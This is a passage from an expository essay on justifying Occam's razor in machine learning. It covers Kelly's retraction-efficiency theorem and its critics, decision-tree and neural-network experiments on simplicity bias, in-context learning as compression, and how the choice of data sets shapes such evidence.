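| Some rule is perfect; no chance | At most \|h\| mistakes | 8 mistakes in any order | Any limit on when the mistakes come |
| None (randomised learner; labels fixed before each prediction) | Expected mistakes ≤ k + √(T\|h\| ln 2/2) | k + 13 | Any promise of success if k is large |

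### Kelly's efficiency theorem

Kelly defends the razor without using random draws or averages, and his goal is to find the true theory instead of to predict well. Almost any bias stops mattering as data accumulate, so he thinks a simplicity bias needs a better defence than that it eventually leads to the truth. In his 2005 paper, he compares recommending the razor for that reason to saying that a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it. He asks instead which methods reach the truth most directly, and measures directness by counting retractions, the times an inquirer gives up an answer.

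Suppose the newcomer wants to know how many varieties of papaya grow on the island. The number is finite, and a new variety may turn up on any market day. After three have turned up, a newcomer who follows the razor answers three. An impatient newcomer answers four. If no fourth variety appears, the impatient newcomer must at some point go back to three, or they would never reach the truth on an island with only three varieties. A fourth may then turn up and force another retraction. The impatient newcomer has now retracted twice, and the one who follows the razor has retracted once. If the island has n varieties, the newcomer who follows the razor retracts at most n − 3 times after seeing the third, while the impatient one may retract n − 2 times.

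*Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* (Mayo-Wilson and Kelly, 2010) generalises the example. Scientists discover "effects", which may take arbitrarily long to appear but which they never forget. The full set of effects determines the true theory. For example, in curve fitting, an effect is a departure from a straight line that only a curve of higher degree can explain, and it can take a long time to detect if the true curve is a very flat parabola. A theory's complexity is the number of steps in the longest chain of growing sets of effects that leads to it, where each step changes which theory is true.

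An Ockham method answers with the uniquely simplest theory that the data allow, or gives no theory at all. A stalwart method also keeps its answer for as long as that answer remains simplest. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly consider methods that converge to the truth and never contradict the data. They prove that the stalwart Ockham methods are exactly those with the lowest worst-case number of retractions at every level of complexity. (The theorem requires, roughly, that no chain of effects stops short while another goes on.)

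The proof constructs data that force a method to retract its theories. The data show only the effects of the simplest theory until the method settles on that theory, as any convergent method must. Then the next effect appears, nothing new follows until the method settles on the next theory, and so on up the chain. A method that starts with a complex theory can first be forced back to the simplest one, which adds a retraction at every level.

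Mayo-Wilson and Kelly show that no random method of inquiry beats the stalwart Ockham methods, even though choosing at random does improve a player's worst case in rock-paper-scissors, compared with always playing rock. *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (2012) applies the argument to programs that infer causes from correlations, whose conclusions can reverse several times as the sample grows. In its simulations, two programs with a bias towards fewer causal links, CPC and GES, came close to the smallest possible number of retractions. A third, PC, takes computational shortcuts and converged less directly.

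### Objections to Kelly's simplicity and speed

Kelly's definition of simplicity avoids one fault of description length because it does not depend on the language used to state a theory. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, illustrates this with Goodman's emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or those examined from some unknown time onwards are blue. An inquirer who holds that all emeralds are green until a blue one turns up retracts at most once. One who predicts a change in 2050 may have to retract if emeralds are still green after that date, and again if they turn blue later. The number of retractions is the same when the theories are stated in terms of grue and bleen.

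Which answer is simplest depends on which possibilities the question allows, rather than on the language used to describe them. Suppose instead that emeralds either stay grue for ever (green until 2050 and blue afterwards) or stop being grue at some other, unknown time. By the same count, "grue" is now the simplest answer. A blog post, *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, and its comments discuss a similar case of Kelly's, in which a device has emitted one particle every ten seconds for a million seconds. If each particle counts as an effect, the razor does not predict another particle ten seconds later, and Kelly accepts this. If each break in the rhythm counts as an effect, the simplest theory is that the rhythm continues unbroken.

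Kelly's razor does not help choose among the 2^128 papaya rules. If each tasted papaya's label counts as an effect, a rule corresponds to a set of 128 labels. No such set contains another, so all the rules that fit are equally simple. An Ockham method must then wait until the labels leave only one candidate before choosing between the copying rule and the contrary rule. Kelly's 2005 paper likewise holds that the razor is not a good idea for inferring arbitrary computable functions.

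The measure of speed is also open to dispute. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly acknowledge that an inquirer who violates the razor does better if nature refutes the simpler theories immediately. They also show that nature can force any convergent method into arbitrarily many errors at every level of complexity above the lowest. So an efficient method need not be quick or usually right, as long as it avoids unnecessary changes of mind. Commenters on the blog post object that the rules seem designed to favor the razor.

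Facing many problems does not strengthen this defence, and averaging over them can even reverse it. Suppose the newcomer visits 1,000 islands where three varieties are visible from the start, and on 900 of them a fourth appears within a week. A follower of the razor retracts 900 times. Someone who says "four" everywhere, and switches to three after a week without a new variety, retracts 100 times. The theorem still holds because it compares worst cases, and on any single island the fourth variety could have appeared after the guesser switched to three, forcing a second retraction. As with the PAC guarantees, the razor's average performance depends on which problems the newcomer meets.

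Fitzpatrick's main objection is that Kelly's theorem gives no reason to expect a theory chosen by the razor to predict the next case better than one picked at random from those that fit the evidence. Passengers board an aircraft because they are confident that accepted aerodynamics will hold tomorrow. Rival theories could fit all the evidence so far but predict that aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. If the razor is what rules these theories out, its justification should support the passengers' confidence. Kelly's theorem supports the razor only as a policy for reaching the truth in the long run.

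Kelly can reply that nobody has solved the problem of induction, so efficiency may be the best justification available. Fitzpatrick agrees that the problem is unsolved but thinks a justification of scientific method is inadequate if it leaves out prediction. Fitzpatrick is right that the theorem cannot justify boarding the aircraft. But it does give someone who must answer now, and will have to correct the answer later, a reason to start with the simplest theory even if the truth is complex.

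## Experiments over many data sets

None of these guarantees shows how often the problems learners face in practice have simple answers. Researchers have studied this by testing a preference for simplicity on collections of data sets.

### Decision trees in the 1990s

Much of the early work used decision trees and the repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), a public collection of data sets on subjects such as medical diagnosis and credit rating. In 1993 Robert Holte compared the trees produced by a sophisticated program with rules that read a single attribute of each case. *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (Webb, 1996) reports that Holte's rules came within a few percentage points of the trees' accuracy on a number of data sets but never beat them. This result was useful to anyone who wanted a rule they could understand, but it didn't test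 the razor directly, because the rules and the trees did not fit the training data equally well.

In 1986 Ross Quinlan, who wrote the best-known tree-learning programs, said he expected the simpler of two trees that classify the whole training set correctly to classify more new cases correctly. Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, tested this by using a massively parallel computer to build every tree that fitted a sample. Their main test problem had five yes/no questions, so there were 32 possible inputs. The correct rule was "yes to X, Y and Z, or yes to both A and B", and the smallest tree that expresses it contains eight tests. In each of 100 trials they trained on 20 inputs and tested on the other 12. On average, 377 trees with eight tests fitted the sample, and only about 18 of these also labelled the other 12 inputs correctly.

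Smaller trees were not always more accurate on average. Error rose between seven tests and 16, but trees with five tests were more accurate than trees with four, and trees with seven were more accurate than trees with six. Murphy and Pazzani found the same pattern after discarding unrepresentative samples. This is partly because no tree with fewer than eight tests can match the right rule on every input. When they trained on 31 of the 32 inputs, every tree with fewer than eight tests that fit those inputs necessarily got the last one wrong. When the right rule was instead just "yes to A" or "yes to A and B", the smallest trees were the most accurate.

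The razor did better when two trees were compared directly. In 1,000 further trials with the eight-test rule, the smaller of two randomly chosen trees that fit the data was more likely to be the more accurate. But when the smallest fitting tree had six tests, a random tree with eight was more accurate 56% of the time and less accurate about 23% of the time. Only someone who already knew the kind of rule involved could have known to add two tests.

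Murphy and Pazzani concluded, as the base-rate argument would suggest, that the best policy depends on which rules a learner tends to meet, and that the razor may be best understood as a claim about which rules those are. They still advised a learner without this knowledge to prefer simple trees, because so many complex trees fit the data that picking among them is hopeless. According to Webb, Murphy's 1995 follow-up confirmed that the best policy depends on the target, finding that a bias towards simplicity worked well for simple targets and a bias towards complexity worked well for complex ones.

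Webb challenged Quinlan's claim using real data. A tree-learning program stops adding tests once the tree accounts for the sample, so some branches cover large regions that contain no training examples. Webb wrote a program that finds such regions in trees built by Quinlan's C4.5 and checks whether nearby examples suggest a different label. It scores a label by (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of relevant examples and P is the number of them with that label. Suppose three examples support the current label of an empty region, and five examples that resemble the region in another respect all have the opposite label. The current label scores 4/5 and the opposite label scores 6/7, so the program adds a test and relabels the region. The new tree is larger but gives every training example the same label as before.

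Webb split each of 13 UCI data sets at random 100 times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. C4.5 produces both a full tree and a pruned one, from which it has removed branches of doubtful value, and Webb enlarged both. Of the 26 comparisons, 15 showed a statistically significant gain in accuracy from the added tests and two showed a significant loss. Averaging Webb's figures over the 13 data sets gives this picture:

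| Tree | Average number of nodes | Average accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 55 | 84.9% |
| Full, enlarged by Webb's program | 84 | 85.6% |
| Pruned | 33 | 85.8% |
| Pruned, enlarged by Webb's program | 51 | 86.2% |

Both experiments compare rules that fit the sample equally well, which is why people read them as evidence against the razor. They refute Quinlan's claim as a general law, at least if simplicity means having few nodes. They don't conflict with the Occam bound, which doesn't compare rules with equal fit. Webb's figures also give some support to a different version of the razor. Pruning gives up some fit to make the tree smaller, and it raised average accuracy by 0.9 points, slightly more than Webb's additions to the full trees did. The best trees in the table were first pruned by C4.5 and then extended by Webb's program.

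Webb's reason was that similar cases tend to have the same label. This assumption is also an inductive bias, and could be called a preference for another kind of simplicity, since it favours rules that usually give neighbouring cases the same label. The experiments therefore left open whether the razor had failed or counting nodes was a poor way to apply it.

### Neural networks with an adjustable bias

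Neural networks have since made counting parts look like an even less promising measure of simplicity. A network often has far more adjustable weights than training examples, and beyond a certain size, adding weights usually lowers its error on new cases. Statisticians had expected such networks to fit the noise in their data and predict badly. Researchers now tend to look at the simplicity of the function a network computes, whatever the network's size.

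Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied this question in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using rules on seven yes/no inputs, like the newcomer's. They measured a rule's complexity by writing its 128 labels in a fixed order and applying a variant of the Lempel–Ziv file-compression method, which reads through the string and adds a word to a dictionary whenever it meets a new pattern. The complexity K is 7 (the base-2 logarithm of 128) times the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading. Identical labels are a special case and score 7, while random labels can score as high as 179. "Copy the answer to question 1" scores low because its string is 64 equal labels followed by 64 opposite ones.

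As with any code, the choice of language affects the scores. Mingard and colleagues note in their 2023 preprint that a much more complicated ordering of the inputs would change them, but their main comparison came out the same way when they replaced Lempel–Ziv complexity with a count based on logical formulas.

Earlier studies had found that networks with random weights mostly compute simple functions, but there was no easy way to switch this bias off and test its effect. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider bell curve, in networks with ten layers of 40 units. When the curve's standard deviation is 1, the bias towards simple functions is strong. When it is 8, the outputs for different inputs are much less closely related, and complex functions are far more common. If the network's width and depth and the weights' standard deviation are all infinite,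 every function is equally likely.

They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until no training errors remained, then tested them on the other 64, repeating this from 1,000 random starting points for each target rule. On simple targets, the strongly biased network made far fewer mistakes. Its advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and on very complex targets both networks did badly. The strongly biased network usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the other network usually learned one more complex.

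The weaker bias was still enormous by ordinary standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. They explain why this was not enough by counting functions. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the probability that a random network computes *some* function of complexity K is roughly

2^K × (the probability of each such function).

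In the strongly biased network, the probability of each function of complexity K falls roughly as 2^(−K). This cancels the growth in the number of functions, so every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), a single function of complexity 100 would still be far less likely than one of complexity 20, but there are so many more of them that the network would be 256 times as likely to compute some function of complexity 100 as some function of complexity 20. Complex functions that fit the sample by luck would then outweigh the simple ones.

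When all complexity levels are equally likely before training, the data can determine which becomes more likely. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the chance of fitting the sample, (1 − ε)^m, for the best few functions at each level by the level's probability before training. This product predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions well for both kinds of network and for several targets and sample sizes.

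Another experiment compared this bias with a fixed limit on complexity. Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity and had an unbiased learner pick at random from the remaining functions that fitted 100 training inputs. This learner's error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and it rose in proportion as they raised the limit. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, so it did not need a limit matched to the target's complexity.

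This is better evidence for the razor than the tree experiments gave against it, because the experimenters changed the preference and kept the size of the network and the training data the same. But the network's bias does not match Lempel–Ziv complexity exactly. With five questions, the rule "tasty when the answers to the last two questions agree" has a simple string, 1001 repeated eight times. None of 100 million random networks computed it, and trained networks did not predict it very well. The parity rule depends on whether the number of yes answers is even. After training on 16 of the 32 inputs for this rule, the network predicted the other 16 less accurately than a coin toss would. With seven questions and 100 training inputs, it learned both rules well.

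Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 small photographs. Starting weights with a wider spread again led to more errors. When they scrambled a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the strongly biased network shrank. They could not repeat the full calculation at this scale, so their explanation for images relies on the similarity to the results on the small problem. They think that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases other than simplicity.

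### Do real data sets have short descriptions?

A bias towards simple functions helps only if real problems have simple answers. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* by using trained networks to compress labels. If a network gives the correct label a high probability, a standard code can store that label in a fraction of a bit. The total length is the number of bits used for all the labels plus the length of a compressed description of the network. For example, if 10,000 yes/no labels take 0.3 bits each and the network takes 2,000 bits, the total is 5,000 bits instead of 10,000. It is practically impossible to compress labels this much if they were decided by coin tosses.

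They compressed the labels of most of the data tables they tried, and of two standard photograph collections, to well below the length of a plain list of them. They conclude that the uniform average behind Wolpert's theorem does not describe such data.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested convolutional networks, which are designed to detect local patterns in images, on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row into a small picture in which every column supplied one pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no meaningful relation to one another. The networks still predicted well, and a version of the Occam bound that allows training errors came close to their actual error rates. Goldblum and colleagues attribute nearly all of this success to the networks' general bias towards simple functions.

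They looked for the same bias in language models. They wrote number sequences as formulas built from addition, multiplication and whole-number division, and measured the complexity of a sequence by its shortest formula. The probability that GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, gave to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, and the largest version of the model favoured simple sequences most. GPT-3 could have learned this from its vast training text. But untrained GPT-2 models with random weights also produced simple sequences of 0s and 1s, meaning ones that repeat a short pattern, far more often than complex ones. Training strengthened the tendency.

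Goldblum and colleagues' most direct test of the razor as a policy used a single learner for both small and large samples, whereas analysts usually fit a simple curve to few data points and a flexible one to many. The learner was a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grew with the square of each term's degree. It did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial on small samples and as well as an unpenalised high-degree one on large samples. They also combined a small image network, which did better on small data sets, with a large one, which did better on a big data set, and penalised reliance on the large one. The combination matched the better network in both cases. These results favour a soft preference for simplicity over a hard limit on complexity, as one would expect from structural risk minimisation.

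### Systems trained on many problems

A learner can also acquire its preference from earlier problems, as in the theory of learned priors. Large language models do something similar through in-context learning, where they pick up a new task from examples in their prompt without any change to their weights. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that training a model to do this rewards simplicity.

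The argument uses a method of compression called prequential coding. A learner encodes the first label with no information, the second after learning from the first example, the third after learning from two, and so on. The better its predictions, the fewer bits each label needs. A learner that finds the pattern after a few examples needs few bits for the rest, while one that considers very complicated rules keeps using more bits for longer. When a model is trained to predict each next label in a long series of problems, training minimises exactly this total number of bits. Training therefore favours a learner that compresses the average problem well.

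To test this, Elmoznino and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three families of artificial problems. One family consisted of straight-line relationships with noise, and another of sums of three sine waves whose frequencies were the same in every problem. The third was based on the game Mastermind, in which the learner must work out a hidden code of eight digits from the scores of random guesses. As a control, they trained an identical network with one change. It had to predict the label of an example that was already in its context, so training rewarded fit to the sample and nothing else. (They squeezed the context through a narrow summary to prevent the network from simply looking up the answer.)

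With long contexts, the two networks predicted new cases equally well. With short ones, the normally trained network was more accurate on all three families, by a wider margin on the harder ones. In a separate test on noisy curves, the control network fitted 15 points with unnecessary high-degree terms, while the normally trained network came close to the true curve.

The control removes the pressure towards simplicity, but it also removes the reward for predicting new cases, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Elmoznino and colleagues came closer to separating them by training a network to predict new examples only in the second half of each sequence, where plenty of data is already available. The network still had to generalise, but training no longer rewarded learning quickly from a few examples. Its total code was longer, as their theory predicts.

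An ordinary network trained from scratch on each problem did worse than the in-context learner when examples were few. With many examples it caught up, and on Mastermind it did better. An in-context learner must fit the data in one pass through its layers, so it can end up with a rule that is too simple. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, did worse on Mastermind than a baseline that used only how often each score had appeared. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but a learner that compresses its training problems well is still not guaranteed to do well on a new kind of problem.

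In these experiments, a rule counts as simple if it is common in the training family. A network trained on sums of three particular sine waves needs only three numbers to describe a new curve of this kind, although the same curve would be complicated for a learner trained only on straight lines.

TabPFN is a transformer for tabular data that Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. Its designers choose which kinds of problem are common by training it on artificial problems drawn from a prior that is said to favour simple structure. If such a system predicts well on real tables, its prior suits them. To show that the preference for simplicity is responsible, one would have to train the same system on problems drawn without that preference and compare the two.

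### Who chose the data sets

People chose to collect the real data sets in these experiments, and Webb saw that this choice matters for the razor. He accepted Schaffer's conservation law, which implies that no bias beats any other over all possible problems, and asked why it should not apply to the problems in the UCI repository. He answered that people define real learning problems for use with learning programs, choosing inputs that they expect to be relevant to the answer in ways the available programs can capture.

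Webb illustrates this with two unrealistic data sets. In one, a random number generator supplies the labels. In the other, each row's label is its number of missing entries, and the learner cannot test whether an entry is missing. Few researchers would worry if their programs failed on either, because a sensible user would not apply machine learning to such data.

The 51 fixed rules show how strong this effect can be. When only 10 of 1,000 problems were genuine, 49 of the 59 fits were flukes, and a test on ten more papayas exposed nearly all of them. If a collector keeps only the problems that pass this test, an experimenter who later tries the policy "adopt the listed rule that fits" on the collection will find that it almost never fails.

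The choice of which facts to record also affects which rules count as simple. A farmer who records seven facts about each papaya will choose colour and softness over the day of the week it was weighed. If the farmer has chosen well, a rule that uses one or two of those facts has a good chance of being right. Occam's razor then works well partly because someone who already knew something about papayas chose the facts that rules can use.

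Some of the experiments remove part of this effect. Goldblum and colleagues gave tables to image networks, which nobody had matched to the problem, so the networks' success can't come from the choice of learner. But people had still chosen the tables and their columns. Mingard and colleagues set their own targets on the seven inputs, and had to use a special procedure to obtain simple ones. If they had drawn a thousand of the 2^128 rules at random, they would almost certainly have found no simple target and no notable difference between their networks. They suggest that the success of neural networks on scientific problems reveals something deep about the structure of nature. It may, but it could also reflect which problems people chose to try.

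Selection can also work against simple answers. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* points out that the problems people most want machines to solve, such as recognising objects, have resisted engineers for decades. These problems are unlikely to have a trivial solution, because somebody would have found it. A very simple rule that seems to work probably relies on a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the data at hand but not elsewhere. The rule "copy the answer to question 1", which was always right on the northern farm and always wrong on the southern one, is an example. The paper therefore recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems, and uses a deliberately small network to detect shortcuts in a data set. Testing on held-back data would not reveal them, because that data usually contains the same shortcuts.

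The experiments support a preference for simplicity on problems that people picked because they expected a learnable pattern, but they support it less on problems where simple methods have already failed. Many users choose problems in the same way as the repository's contributors, so they can treat its data sets as a fair sample of what they will meet next. The data sets aren't a fair sample for someone who runs a learner automatically on every table in a company's files, with no prior reason to expect a pattern in any of them.
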